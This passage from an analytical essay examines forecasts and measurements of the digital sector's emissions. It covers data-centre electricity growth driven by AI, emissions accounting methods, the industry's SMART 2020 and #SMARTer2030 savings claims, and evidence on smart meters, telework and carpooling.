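In 2015, Andrae and Tomas Edler published more careful projections, with a best and a worst case for every year to 2030. They projected that the sector would produce about 1.5% of world emissions in 2020 in the best case and 6.3% in the worst. Andrae later told Freitag and colleagues that the best case was more realistic for 2020. Even the best case was too high for data centres, at 217 Mt compared with Malmodin's figure of 125 Mt. Belkhir and Ahmed Elmeligi had projected 495 Mt for data centres, which Belkhir also conceded was an overestimate.

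Both teams relied on old data. Belkhir and Elmeligi's figures for data centres dated from 2008, and some of Andrae and Edler's from 2011. Both assumed that energy use would keep growing exponentially. Efficiency improves so quickly that a small mistake about its pace has large effects. Gritsenko, Aaen and Flyvbjerg (2024), in *Rethinking Digitalization and Climate*, cite a finding that the electricity needed to transmit a given amount of data has halved every two years since 2000. Over ten years, that is a 32-fold improvement. A forecaster who expected halving every three years would have allowed for only a tenfold improvement and overestimated electricity use by a factor of three, even with a perfect forecast of traffic.

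Eric Masanet and colleagues estimated in 2020 that the world's data centres used 205 TWh in 2018, close to Malmodin's 223 TWh for 2020. They showed that operators had learned to run many jobs on one server, that servers and storage needed less power for the same work, and that companies had moved their computing from small server rooms to large data centres with better cooling. By Ericsson's count, data-centre electricity use rose by only 25 TWh in the decade to 2020.

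Masanet's agreement with Malmodin also makes Malmodin's total more credible, since Masanet did not work for the industry. But their agreement covers only data centres, which produced about a sixth of the sector's emissions. Employment in the industry does not explain who overestimated emissions, because Andrae and Edler, who overestimated them, worked for Huawei.

### Data-centre growth since 2020

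Data centres have since begun to grow much faster. According to Ericsson's *Decrease in ICT's carbon footprint slows down*, their electricity use rose by about 90 TWh between 2020 and 2024, largely because of AI. The sector's total emissions still fell slightly, from about 780 Mt (a small revision of the earlier figure for 2020) to 750 Mt, because companies bought more renewable power and the world's power stations burned less fossil fuel for each unit of electricity.

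The International Energy Agency (IEA) published its first major forecast of AI's energy use in April 2025. Data centres then used about 1.5% of the world's electricity, and the agency expected their use to more than double from its 2024 level, to roughly 945 TWh by 2030, according to The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025). A year later, the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reported that data centres had used 485 TWh in 2025, 17% more than in 2024, and that use in AI-focused data centres had grown by 50%. It projected 950 TWh in 2030, about 3% of world electricity demand. In November 2026 the agency raised its projection again, to roughly 1,000 TWh, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026).

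This forecast has done well so far. Growth in 2025 matched it, and the agency has changed its figure for 2030 by only about 6% in a year and a half. However, one year is a weak test of a five-year forecast, and the agency thinks demand could be higher after 2030.

Efficiency is still improving, by some measures faster than in the 2010s. The IEA finds that the energy used per AI task has recently fallen by a factor of at least ten each year. But newer uses, such as video generation and AI agents that work through long tasks by themselves, can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer. If the energy for each task falls by 90%, but a user moves from short text queries to agent tasks that need 500 times as much, the energy per request rises 50-fold.

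Emissions should grow more slowly than electricity use, because grids are getting cleaner. The IEA expects carbon dioxide emissions from data centres to rise by 70% by 2030 (Kitson, 2026, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*). In its April update, the agency projected that they would double to about 350 Mt in 2035, roughly 2% of the power sector's emissions. Much depends on where the electricity comes from. Grid connections take a long time to get, so some American developers are building gas-fired power plants beside their data centres. The agency thinks 15 to 27 gigawatts of these plants could be running by 2030.

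Ericsson forecasts much slower growth, with the whole sector, including networks and devices, using a little over 1,200 TWh of electricity in 2030, only about 100 TWh more than in 2024. By the IEA's figures, data centres alone increased their use by about 70 TWh in 2025 and will add another 465 TWh by 2030. The two organisations do not count the same facilities, as the IEA's total for 2024 is about 100 TWh higher than Ericsson's, but that cannot explain such different growth. Ericsson assumes that growth will return to its earlier pace after 2025. This looks doubtful, because the IEA expects the largest technology companies, which spent over $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, to spend 75% more in 2026. Ericsson says its forecast depends on how AI develops.

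The optimistic forecasts of the sector's emissions already look too low. Around 2020, Malmodin suggested that the sector could halve its emissions to 365 Mt by 2030 with a collective effort and a shift to renewable power. Ericsson now expects about 700 Mt. According to ITU's *Build an evidence base on the environmental impacts of digital technologies*, the sector would have to cut emissions by 45% by 2030 to be in line with limiting global warming to 1.5°C.

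### Two ways to count a company's electricity

A company's published emissions depend heavily on how it counts electricity. Suppose a data centre uses 1 billion kWh a year in a region where each kWh causes 0.4 kg of emissions. The **location-based** method gives 400,000 tonnes. If the company also signs a contract with a wind farm in another region for 900 million kWh a year, the **market-based** method lets it count that much of its electricity as emission-free. It then reports 40,000 tonnes, from the other 100 million kWh. The power stations near the data centre burn the same amount of fuel with or without the contract.

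The market-based figure can reflect a real reduction in emissions somewhere if the wind farm's owner would not have built it without the contract. If the wind farm was already running and selling its power, the contract changes little except the company's reported emissions. Deciding which case applies requires a baseline, just as for avoided emissions. So part of the footprint, which is supposed to be the measurable half of the ratio, can also depend on an estimate of what would have happened without the contract.

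The choice already affects estimates for the sector. In Ericsson's figures for 2020, networks caused about 0.63 kg of emissions for each kWh they used, and data centres 0.43 kg. At the networks' rate, the 223 TWh that data centres used would have caused 140 Mt instead of 95 Mt. Some of the gap may exist because data centres tend to be in places with cleaner grids, but Ericsson also points to the renewable power their operators use. The 45 Mt difference was small in a total of 764 Mt, but it would matter much more if data centres used four times as much electricity.

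Google's 2025 results show how far the two methods can diverge. Its electricity use rose by 37%, while its emissions from fuel and purchased electricity fell by 2%, according to ESG Today's *Google Cuts Operational Emissions, But Says Moonshot Climate Goals “Getting Harder”*. Google attributes the fall to its purchases of clean energy. ESG Dive reports that Google uses the market-based method for the emissions it counts towards its climate target. Under the location-based method, emissions from electricity would have risen by about 37% if the grids Google uses had stayed as clean as the year before.

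Google's clean-energy contracts for its own data centres do little to reduce the emissions from making chips, steel and concrete. Its supply-chain emissions grew by 25% in 2025, according to PPC Land's *Google cuts operational emissions 2% as AI supply chain emissions rise 25%*. Its total emissions rose by 18% and are now more than 80% above their 2019 level, according to Trellis' *Google's AI expansion weighs heavily on climate goals*, although the company aims for net-zero emissions by 2030. This total leaves out some purchases that Google considers peripheral to its business, and Google lowers it further by counting certificates that cover part of its suppliers' electricity.

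Google calls its climate goals "moonshots" and says it always meant them to be aspirational. Google's *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report* also states that the emissions the company avoided in 2025 were seven times its 2019 footprint. These savings came from its own carbon-reduction projects, not from customers' use of its products. The footprint has grown by more than 80% since 2019, so the emissions avoided in 2025 were less than four times that year's footprint.

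Emissions are also rising at other digital companies. *Greening Digital Companies 2026* (2026), by ITU and the World Benchmarking Alliance, a non-profit organisation, covers 200 of them. According to The Guardian Nigeria's *Digital companies emit 301m tonnes of carbon as AI drives energy surge*, these companies emitted 301 Mt in 2024, and their emissions have kept rising despite better reporting and more use of renewable electricity.

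### The case against predicting the footprint at all

Gritsenko and colleagues argue that people should stop making these forecasts, since so many have proved too high or too low. They consider the digital footprint "unknowable". They define the footprint more broadly than most, as the net sum of all emissions connected with digital technology, including its effects on how people live and what they buy.

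They dispute three assumptions behind the usual forecasts. The first is that analysts can quantify the footprint. Supply chains have no clear end, changes in behaviour are even harder to measure, and published estimates of environmental impact can differ by a factor of up to 100. The second is that technology changes in bursts and then settles down, whereas developers constantly modify digital products and combine them into new ones. The third is that digital projects will deliver what their planners promised. Bent Flyvbjerg, one of the three authors, studied 5,392 such projects with other colleagues. Almost one in five went over budget by 50% or more, and those projects had an average overrun of 447%. Because a few extreme cases affect the average so much, the average of past projects is a poor guide to the next one.

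Gritsenko and colleagues would rather put effort into cutting emissions than into forecasting them. They compare renewable energy to a tsunami wall, which protects a town even though nobody knows when the next wave will come or how high it will be. If all electricity were clean, a wrong forecast of data centres' electricity needs would do far less damage to the climate.

Long-range forecasts of the sector's own emissions have been unreliable. McKinsey's forecast was nearly double the actual figure after twelve years, and Andrae and Edler's worst case was about four times their best case after only five. A forecaster who learned from these mistakes and extended the stable trend of the 2010s would have missed the growth that came with AI.

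Their argument is weaker for direct emissions in the recent past. Much of the disagreement about 2020 arises because analysts count different things, and two separate teams' estimates of data-centre electricity use are within 10% of each other. The evidence on cost overruns also concerns money rather than emissions, although a failed project still causes emissions without saving any.

Planners still need forecasts. Engineers building a tsunami wall have to choose its height, and a grid operator has to decide years ahead how many power lines and wind farms a region will need. For these decisions, a range that is revised every year, like the IEA's, is more useful than a single figure for 2030 or no figure. An enablement ratio for 2030 also needs a forecast of the savings, and every objection that Gritsenko and colleagues raise applies more strongly to that forecast.

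## Whether the savings forecast for 2020 appeared

World emissions were far above the levels that the SMART forecasts implied. If McKinsey's baseline had been right and all 7.8 Gt of savings had appeared, the world would have emitted 44.1 Gt in 2020. The same calculation for BCG's 2012 forecast gives 45.9 Gt. The United Nations estimate for 2018 was 55.3 Gt.

Roussilhe (2021), in *Que peut le numérique pour la transition écologique ?* ("What can digital technology do for the ecological transition?"), made this comparison for the SMART reports and found no visible reduction. He used a figure of 52.4 Gt for 2019, which appears to leave out deforestation and other land-use change. McKinsey counted land use, which made up 14% of world emissions in 2002. The 55.3 Gt figure also includes it, so it is the fairer one to use. Stopping before 2020 also avoids the pandemic's cuts to travel and factory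 output, which were unrelated to smart grids.

The 55.3 Gt is 3.4 Gt above McKinsey's baseline for 2020 and almost equal to BCG's. At first sight, emissions followed business as usual.

### Why the world total settles so little

Emissions records cannot disprove that the 7.8 Gt of savings appeared, since the world might otherwise have emitted 63.1 Gt. But if so, McKinsey's baseline was too low by 11.2 Gt, or more than a fifth, and readers would have little reason to trust the savings that McKinsey calculated from it.

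Low total emissions would not have proved the forecast right either. If governments had achieved all 14.1 Gt of McKinsey's non-digital cuts and none of the digital savings, emissions would have been 37.8 Gt, well below 44.1 Gt. A long recession could also have lowered emissions.

McKinsey and BCG made their baseline projections for 2020 only four years apart, yet the two projections differ by 3.1 Gt. A saving much smaller than that could not be distinguished from error in the baseline. The world total is therefore good evidence against a correct baseline combined with the full forecast savings, but it cannot show whether digital technology saved 1 Gt, saved nothing or added to emissions.

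GeSI also claimed that digital technology could hold emissions at their 2015 level, roughly 52 Gt, until 2030. The UN Environment Programme put 2024 emissions at 57.7 Gt. Revisions to the statistics may explain part of the difference, but emissions have clearly not stayed level.

If emissions were still 57.7 Gt in 2030, they would be 5.8 Gt below Accenture's baseline of 63.5 Gt, and the industry could present the difference as nearly half of the promised saving. Roussilhe points out that Accenture used the IPCC's most pessimistic scenario as its baseline. Emissions could be well below that baseline even if digital technology saved nothing.

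### Four regional forecasts

Narrower forecasts are easier to test because fewer things affect the result. The Climate Group studied four cases in detail in 2008: electricity grids in India, factory motors in China, buildings in North America and freight in Europe.

| Case | Forecast or expectation in 2008 | Later record |
|---|---|---|
| India, electricity | Power-sector emissions grow by 4% a year; better grids could save 95 Mt in 2020 | Carbon dioxide from electricity generation rose by 107% from 2005 to 2017, about 6% a year |
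| North America, buildings | Emissions could be 15%, or 420 Mt, below the baseline in 2020 | US carbon dioxide from fuel burned in buildings fell by 10% from 2005 to 2017 |
| Europe, transport | Transport emissions grow by 1.8% a year; smart logistics could save 225 Mt in 2020 | EU transport emissions fell by 3% from 2005 to 2018 |

The records in the table come from official data that Roussilhe compiled. Their coverage and dates do not exactly match those of the forecasts, so only large differences between the records and the forecasts are meaningful.

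The Climate Group thought smart grids could cut India's grid losses, which were 32% in 2007, by 30%. The International Energy Agency already expected losses to fall to 22% by 2020, and a further 30% cut would bring them to about 15%.

Only losses close to 15% would support the forecast. A fall from 32% in 2007 to 22% could be mistaken for the forecast 30% cut, but the agency had expected that whole fall anyway. Even if losses fell to about 15%, the Indian government could claim much of the credit, because it launched a programme in 2008 to get losses below 15% and offered to lend utilities half the money they needed for the investment.

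In India, the expected saving was small compared with the growth in demand. Emissions from the country's power stations more than doubled in twelve years, growing about 50% faster than The Climate Group had expected.

The Climate Group estimated that more efficient motor systems could cut Chinese industry's energy use by 10% and save 200 Mt by 2020. Most of the savings would come from variable-speed drives, which let a motor slow down when it has less work to do.

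A general improvement in the energy efficiency of Chinese factories would be weak evidence about this forecast, because the government was already promoting efficiency. It had set a national goal of improving energy efficiency by 20% between 2005 and 2010, and was auditing the 1,008 most energy-intensive businesses and subsidising efficient motors and some of the drives. To test the forecast fairly, researchers would need to count the motors that received drives and compare their electricity use with that of similar motors without them. They would also need to estimate how many factories would have bought the drives for the subsidy alone.

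Emissions from American buildings moved in the forecast direction, but the 10% fall covers only the fuel burned in the buildings themselves, such as gas for heating. The forecast for North America also included the electricity they use. Emissions from US power stations fell by 23% over the same period, and cleaner electricity reduces an office building's emissions even if its controls stay the same.

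Weather and insulation also strongly affect emissions from buildings. Roussilhe compares two highly digital countries. In South Korea, emissions from buildings fell by 14% between 2005 and 2017, and in Australia they rose by 18%. He suggests that hotter summers, which increase the use of air conditioning, help explain the Australian rise. The spread of digital technology was plainly not the main influence on either figure. Comparing energy use per square metre in similar buildings with and without automatic controls would provide much better evidence.

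In Europe, the forecast seems to have done well. If transport emissions in the European Union had grown by 1.8% a year from 2005, they would have reached about 1,235 Mt in 2018. They were 946 Mt, 23% lower. The gap of almost 290 Mt is larger than the 225 Mt that The Climate Group hoped to save through better logistics.

The timing suggests that transport emissions fell for other reasons. Roussilhe notes that they peaked in many European countries around 2007 and have been flat since 2010. In the United Kingdom they fell from a peak of 137.5 Mt to 124.5 Mt in 2010 and were still 124.4 Mt in 2018, so most of the fall coincided with the financial crisis. Smartphones, route planning and vehicle tracking spread mainly in the following decade, when emissions hardly changed. These technologies may have prevented a rise, but they are unlikely to have caused the earlier fall.

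The European case is a reason for caution in using India or the world total as evidence against the industry, because a forecast can appear to succeed or fail for reasons unrelated to its accuracy.

### Testing savings that the industry says have already happened

GSMA's claim that mobile technology avoided 2.1 Gt of emissions in 2018 should be easier to test because it concerns a past year. Roussilhe compared the claimed savings with world, European and national emissions, and concluded that the savings were either invisible or too small to offset the growth in emissions.

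At world level, this is weak evidence against GSMA's claim, because the claimed saving is less than 4% of world emissions and smaller than the difference between McKinsey's and BCG's baselines. Europe offers a closer test.

| Sector in the European Union | Change in emissions | Total fall | Saving in 2018 claimed by GSMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings | 691 to 568 Mt, 2005–2018 | 123 Mt | 27.8 Mt |
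| Energy | 1,710 to 1,260 Mt, 2005–2017 | 450 Mt | 19.8 Mt |
| Transport | 979 to 946 Mt, 2005–2018 | 33 Mt | 127.7 Mt |

It is better to compare GSMA's savings for buildings and energy with the total fall in emissions since 2005, because each saving is a gap from a baseline and could have built up over many years. On that basis, mobile technology would account for 23% of the fall in emissions from buildings and 4% of the fall from energy. The first figure seems high, given how much insulation and mild winters contribute, but neither is impossible. Roussilhe instead compares the savings with the average fall per year, which was about 10 Mt for buildings and makes GSMA's saving of 27.8 Mt look impossibly large.

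GSMA's claim is hardest to defend for transport, where the claimed saving is almost four times the total fall in emissions. The claim would be true only if emissions would have risen by about 10% between 2005 and 2018 without mobile technology. Roussilhe considers this too optimistic, but he also reports that the number of vehicles on Europe's roads grew by about 1.4% a year from 2000 to 2017. At that rate the fleet would grow by a fifth in thirteen years, so a 10% rise in emissions is conceivable, and GSMA's figure looks doubtful but is not refuted.

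World transport emissions rose by 21% between 2005 and 2017. In South Korea, one of the most digital countries, they rose by 17%. Roussilhe found no link across GSMA's 14 sample countries between how digital a country was and how its transport emissions changed. With so few countries, at such different levels of income, he could easily have missed a moderate effect.

He offers three possible explanations for the missing effect in buildings: the savings may be too small to offset the sector's growth, the world average may hide improvements in the most digital countries, or the industry may have overestimated the savings. All three could be true at once, but they have different consequences for policy. If growth in floor space hides a real saving, governments should keep the technology and deal with the growth, but if there was never a saving, they should spend the money on insulation.

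### What became of the SMART 2020 programme

*SMART 2020* was also the name of a Climate Group programme that tried to get the technologies adopted. *Power and Politics in Decarbonization Pathways* (Tozer, 2016), a working paper from the University of Toronto's Munk School, traces the programme's history through documents and interviews conducted in 2014. It shows why the forecast's adoption rates were so hard to reach, but it cannot show how much carbon the technologies saved.

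Technology companies took up the idea quickly because they had a commercial interest in it and it improved the reputation of an industry that critics were attacking for its energy use. But few customers were asking for the products, so from about 2010 the programme concentrated on cities, which were large potential buyers and often had mayors who wanted to act on climate change.

The companies offered more than the cities could use. Some proposed to overhaul a city's entire energy system and run it from central dashboards. A member of The Climate Group's staff told Tozer that the companies did not understand how cities operated, and that a city might have to begin with the air conditioning in one or two office buildings. People also objected to how much monitoring and control the plans involved. Cisco's Connected Urban Development programme, which had become part of the effort, closed after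 these difficulties and after its funding ended.

The Climate Group then tried to start with the problems cities themselves wanted to solve. By then, other organisations were using "smart city" to mean open data and better contact between citizens and local government. This brought wider political support, since politicians thought voters cared more about being heard than about energy efficiency. It also meant many of the new projects had little to do with emissions.

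Tozer counted seven pilot projects from the Cisco programme and twenty from a later partnership. They had not yet grown into full programmes, and an official in Bristol, one of the cities involved, called making that transition a key problem that nobody had solved. Progress was slower than The Climate Group had expected in 2008, and Tozer found the effect on emissions hard to quantify. She expected the work with cities to move to another organisation, because it no longer fitted The Climate Group's focus on companies, states and regions.

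Twenty-seven pilots are very few compared with the adoption the forecast assumed, which included building management systems in 40% of new offices and shops. But it would be wrong to judge the technologies by this programme alone, because electricity companies could install smart meters and hauliers could buy route-planning software without The Climate Group's involvement.

The sponsors had made their own promises in 2008. GeSI's chair, Luis Neves, said that GeSI would work with other industries to achieve the potential savings. Most of the individual companies' commitments in the same report concerned their own emissions, but Telefónica also promised to calculate how much its products reduced emissions. GeSI's next two reports did not compare the 2008 forecast with results.

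### Can a potential be wrong?

The industry's defence is that it said only what digital technology *could* save. The Climate Group wrote that the savings would come close to 8 Gt "if all enabling opportunities are adopted". It called the wide use of management systems in new North American buildings "possible, but not inevitable". It also mentioned that, by 2008, the paperless office had failed to materialise and fewer people were teleworking than expected.

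No level of emissions in 2020 could disprove a claim about what technology "could" save, but parts of the claim can still be false. Trials can test whether the technology saves the stated amount wherever people use it. The claim also depends on facts about the time it was made, and BCG's lower figure for grid losses revealed one mistake of this kind long before 2020.

The assumed savings can also be implausible from the start. Roussilhe lists Accenture's assumptions for 2030, including a 65% cut in emissions from livestock digestion, with 75% adoption of digital farming methods in OECD countries. Three years earlier, BCG had used a 20% cut in methane for cattle on well-managed pasture. Accenture based its adoption rates on the consultancy Gartner's general theory of how new technologies spread, and took a 30% cut in travel to schools, universities and training from an unpublished internal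 analysis. Even an estimate of what is possible needs better support than this.

*SMART 2020* also presented its savings as realistic, not just possible. The Climate Group wrote that the analysis had used historic trends to derive a "highly pragmatic set of impacts". The slow progress in cities counts against that claim. The five-to-one ratio also needs a realistic savings figure. Savings that might happen only in favourable conditions cannot reassure anyone about the sector's own emissions, which will happen even without those conditions.

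### How the figures were used afterwards

The defence is much weaker if the industry cites a potential saving when asking for money or laws. In *Digital action = Climate action* (2021), DIGITALEUROPE, the European trade association for digital companies, told policymakers that digital technologies had "the potential" to help other industries save 20% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions by 2030. According to a note, its figures are based on the method of Accenture's 2015 study. DIGITALEUROPE asked for more public research funding, faster construction of fibre and 5G networks, and legislation to encourage digital technology.

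The quotation keeps the word "potential", so it is fair to Accenture. But the argument works only if the spending is likely to produce savings of roughly that size. It is in effect a forecast that the savings will follow if governments provide the money and the rules. A government can fairly ask what happened after similar requests in 2008.

DIGITALEUROPE supported its case with 22 examples from its members, and wrote of the solutions that "we just need to scale them up". Scaling up was the step at which the city projects in Tozer's study had stalled. Some of the examples are also very small. Airbus estimated that sharing more precise flight paths with air traffic controllers could save European jets 65,000 tonnes of fuel a year, which is about 0.2 Mt of carbon dioxide, compared with Accenture's headline total of 12,000 Mt.

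GSMA's report had a similar purpose. According to Roussilhe, one of its stated aims was to attract investment, after the European Union identified digital technology in June 2019 as a sector for sustainable investment. He does not object to a trade association seeking investment, but concludes that governments should not base climate policy on GSMA's or Accenture's figures.

DIGITALEUROPE acknowledged that no international standard existed for measuring how much digital products reduce emissions in other industries. It asked the European Union to collect baseline data, identify missing statistics and set targets for each sector. These requests were sensible, but they came thirteen years after *SMART 2020*. If that report's sponsors had recorded in 2008 how many motors, buildings and lorries already used the technology, and how much energy they consumed, much of the forecast for 2020 could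 now be checked.

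## Assumed and measured savings from meters, telework and transport apps

Studies of single products test the forecasts better than national emissions data do. A researcher can compare homes that have a smart meter with similar homes that don't, without having to model the economy or the weather. Such studies can check how much each user saves, and sales or travel records can show how many people adopted the product.

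Two reviews from the University of Oxford bring together much of this research. *Evidence Synthesis of Indirect Impacts of Digitalisation on Energy and Emissions*, by Wilson, Agnew and colleagues, covers transport, shopping and industry. *Mapping and Quantifying the Impacts of Digital Applications on Energy Use*, by Wilson, Pettifor and colleagues, concentrates on buildings. Vlad Coroamă, who led the work on method described earlier, co-wrote the buildings review. For buildings, transport and shopping, both teams converted published results into percentage changes from a case without the technology, and they looked for increases in energy use as well as savings.

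Many of the results come from simulations, particularly for products that few people use yet. Each range also runs from the lowest to the highest result in the literature, so it gives little indication of what is typical.

### Smart meters

A smart meter records energy use through the day and sends the readings to the supplier, but this saves energy only if somebody looks at the readings and turns something off. McKinsey assumed in 2008 that such feedback would cut consumption by 5%, which accounted for 0.28 Gt of the savings in *SMART 2020*. GSMA, the mobile operators' association, later chose 3% "to be conservative", from a range of 3 to 15% that studies had estimated for homes with smart meters (*Methodology Buildings Sector research*, 2021).

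The best measurements support the low end: the studies with random samples that Coroamă and colleagues cite found savings of about 2%. GSMA's 3% is fairly close to what ordinary households save, while McKinsey's 5% was two and a half times the measured figure. With a 2% saving and the same adoption, McKinsey's estimate would fall from 0.28 Gt to 0.11 Gt.

GSMA was less cautious about workplaces. It assumed that smart meters would cut electricity use by 10 to 15% and gas use by 20 to 25% in the commercial buildings that had them, and cited only a "range of studies". The gas figure is about seven times the one for households. Offices may have more to switch off than homes do, but GSMA gives no reason for so large a difference.

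More detailed feedback may work better. Some software breaks a home's electricity use down by appliance, so the household can see what each one costs to run. Wilson and colleagues found ten studies of this kind of feedback, with savings of 3.5 to 24% and a median of 12.6%. People who agree to take part in these studies are probably unusually interested in electricity, so savings from a national programme would probably be smaller.

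Accenture's assumption for 2030 looks far bolder than any of these, but it is more limited than Roussilhe suggests. Roussilhe reads GeSI's *#SMARTer2030* as assuming a 40% cut in household energy use. In the report's appendix, 40% is the maximum cut in emissions, and it applies only to homes that adopt smart building technology, which includes automatic controls and fault detection as well as meters. Accenture expected 30% of homes in OECD countries to adopt it by 2030, and 20% elsewhere, so the average cut across all homes is 12% in OECD countries and 8% in the rest.

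The evidence for the 40% is still thin, since Accenture took it from a brochure for its own smart building services. This technology accounted for only 0.78 Gt of the 1.96 Gt that Accenture credited to smart buildings. The other 1.18 Gt came from an assumption that smart metering, better matching of supply to demand, changed habits and more efficient devices would cut energy production by 20% where people adopted them. Accenture cited only "team analysis" for that figure.

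### Heating, lighting and building controls

Controls that act automatically have a better record than meters, and here McKinsey's assumptions hold up well.

| Technology | Saving McKinsey assumed | Median in the Oxford review | Range in the Oxford review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy management systems | 12% in homes and shops | 24% | 90% saving to 9% increase |
| Automatic heating and cooling | 13% | 19%, for smart heating | 36% saving to 2% increase |
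| Automatic lighting | 16% | 39% | 73% saving to 3% saving |

All three medians are higher than McKinsey's figures. If real buildings achieved only half the median savings, they would save 12%, 9% and 20%, still close to the forecast. Coroamă and colleagues suggest cutting volunteers' results to a fifth or less, and the same cut here would leave the savings well below it. But a motion sensor turns off the light in an empty corridor whatever the occupants think about energy, so participants' enthusiasm should matter less here than it does for meters.

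McKinsey's figure of 36% savings from management systems in offices is harder to support. GSMA assumed savings of about 15% from connected heating and air conditioning, the low end of the 15 to 30% it found in studies.

Convenience can reduce the saving. Wilson and colleagues note that people who can switch on the heating from their phones may heat their homes more, and that some leave smart lights on to deter burglars. The equipment also adds to energy use and emissions. France Stratégie, the French government's policy research body, estimated the effect of fitting 30 million French homes with intelligent heating. In its optimistic scenario, this would save 20 TWh of energy and 4 Mt of carbon dioxide a year, or about 670 kWh and 130 kg per home. Under less favourable assumptions, the equipment's own energy use and emissions would exceed the savings, and France would use 2 TWh more energy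 and emit 0.1 Mt more carbon dioxide a year.

Those 30 million homes are most of the homes in France. A cheaper programme might start with large, badly controlled buildings, where each sensor can prevent more waste.

### Telework

The Climate Group expected telework to save 260 Mt in 2020, more than half of the total saving it expected from replacing physical goods and travel. It put emissions from commuters and the buildings they work in at 830 Mt and assumed an "ambitious" 31% cut. Much of that cut had to come from offices. McKinsey assumed that telework would cut emissions by 60% in 80% of office buildings, or nearly half of all office emissions.

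Employers can save that much only if they give up office space. The Climate Group itself pointed out that the benefit is much smaller when people work at home fewer than three days a week, because the employer still has to keep an office for them.

For 2030, Accenture assumed that teleworkers would cut their commuting by 53%. It took the figure from a report by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, which had taken it from work published in 2003. Accenture also assumed that teleworkers would make up to 80% fewer business trips, "in line with commuting impact", although its commuting figure was 53%.

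The 53% is plausible for the commute alone. A British Department for Transport study, which The Climate Group cited in 2008, found that teleworkers drove 48 to 77% fewer miles to work. But their total mileage fell by only 11 to 19%, because people also drive to shops, schools and friends, and teleworkers made some extra trips from home.

Later research on telework has found similar results. Wilson and colleagues relied mainly on a systematic review of 39 studies. The results range from a 20% fall to a 4% rise in distance driven, and from a 15% saving in energy use to almost none. Researchers find large savings when they count only the commute, but small ones when they also count leisure trips, home heating and longer commutes after people move house.

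Suppose a woman lives 20 km from her office and drives there and back five days a week, or 200 km. If she starts working at home on two of those days, she drives 120 km. Because she commutes less often, she then moves to a village 30 km from the office, and her three round trips come to 180 km. She also makes two separate 10 km shopping trips a week for errands she used to combine with the drive home, which brings her total back to 200 km. A survey that counted only her commuting days would show a 40% reduction, although she drives as far as before.

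Travel restrictions during the pandemic pushed many more people into telework. Wilson and colleagues report that this increase has lasted and that the evidence for extra non-work travel has become stronger. They judge telework beneficial on the whole, but find only modest savings for the economy in studies that count most of its effects.

The pandemic also makes it harder to judge how much of the savings from telework to credit to technology. Video calls let people comply with the restrictions, but the same software had been available for years to employers who did not want it.

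France Stratégie used French research on rebound to estimate that France would now avoid 1 to 4 Mt of carbon dioxide a year if 10 million people worked at home one day a week. That is 100 to 400 kg per worker, a fourfold range that depends on how teleworkers behave and how flexibly employers use their offices. The Climate Group had cited an American estimate of 75 to 100 Mt from up to 30 million people working at home, which is at least 2.5 tonnes each. Multiplying the highest French figure by five, to represent a full week at home, gives only 2 tonnes. Some difference is reasonable because Americans drive more.

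### Carpooling

Most cars have empty seats, which carpooling apps try to fill by matching drivers with passengers. Accenture assumed that half of the potential users in OECD countries and 40% elsewhere would share rides by 2030, and that those who did would cut the distance they drove by 30%. The 30% figure again came from Accenture's own "team analysis". Ride sharing accounted for about 0.6 Gt of the savings in *#SMARTer2030*.

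France offers a good test because its government has actively promoted carpooling. Biard (2023), in *Is there a passenger in the car?*, reports that platforms arranged 14,000 journeys a day in 2022, or 0.013% of daily car journeys. According to CITEGO, a French online resource on cities, local transport authorities subsidised 95% of the journeys in the official register that year. They paid drivers according to distance and the number of passengers, and some passengers travelled free. Almost all the places with the most journeys had subsidies, so much of the small saving should be credited to public funding.

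France's national target is 3 million carpool journeys a day. France Stratégie based its scenarios on the government's plan for 2.1 million additional journeys, 150 times the number that platforms arranged in 2022. The difference between the two official figures implies that people already made about 900,000 carpool journeys a day, nearly all of them without a platform, presumably by asking a colleague or neighbour.

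Estimates of carpooling's potential savings vary widely and are much larger than what the platforms have achieved. A French model described in CITEGO's *Determining the potential of carpooling* shows carbon dioxide emissions falling by 4 to 6.6%, with at least 2% fewer vehicles on rural roads and almost 16% fewer in dense cities. *Ride-pooling adoption model for CO2 emission estimation* (2024) cites models in which pooled commuting cuts emissions by more than 30%, and other studies in which shared mobility cuts passenger transport emissions by at least 6.3%. For Germany, *Energy and GHG saving potentials of sufficiency measures* (2025) compares two studies that put the potential savings from ride sharing at 15.8 and 3.4 Mt a year. The second estimate is probably so much lower because it covers only some materials, such as steel, aluminium and plastics.

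Rasoldier and colleagues (2022), in *How realistic are claims about the benefits of using digital technologies*, used carpooling to illustrate the flaws in such estimates. Most papers they examined did not adequately explain their scenarios or choice of baseline. Researchers also rarely asked how a digital product would fit into a realistic plan for cutting emissions.

The saving from sharing a car depends heavily on the baseline, which is how the passenger would otherwise have travelled. The app records the same shared journey whatever the baseline. If two neighbours would otherwise have driven 20 km each, sharing a car saves 20 km of driving. But if the passenger would have taken a bus that runs anyway, sharing saves nothing, and a 3 km detour to pick her up adds to emissions.

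In a later paper, *Assessing the Potential of Carpooling for Reducing Vehicle Kilometers Traveled*, Rasoldier and colleagues calculated the most that two carpooling schemes could achieve for local travel. They found that even under the most favourable assumptions, France would need massive adoption of carpooling to meet its national and local targets.

Fuller cars would reduce emissions. Biard cites an estimate that falling car occupancy since the 1960s explains 28% of the growth in French transport emissions. But occupancy fell even though people could telephone their neighbours to arrange shared trips, so the lack of a matching service was probably not the main obstacle to carpooling.

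### Ride-hailing and car sharing

Ride-hailing apps such as Uber attracted users easily. In 2015 GeSI cited Uber's growth as a sign that the digital economy was ready to grow rapidly, and marvelled that a start-up had built a $40 billion taxi business without owning a car.

Wilson and colleagues found five studies of ride-hailing, mainly observational and from American cities. The studies estimated that distance driven was 82 to 90% higher, and energy use 41 to 90% higher, than for the same travel without the apps. Drivers cover long distances without a passenger, and some passengers would otherwise have taken a bus. If a driver travels 5 km to collect someone and then takes her 10 km, the car covers 15 km. She would have driven only 10 km in her own car, and taking the bus would have added no car journey.

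Ordinary ride-hailing increases emissions, but shared ride-hailing, in which strangers travelling in the same direction share a car, might reduce them. Studies find that sharing cuts distance driven by 18 to 55%, but these studies are simulations because so few people use the service. The savings are largest when planners run shared cars as part of a public transport system, whereas companies seeking profit tend to draw passengers away from buses.

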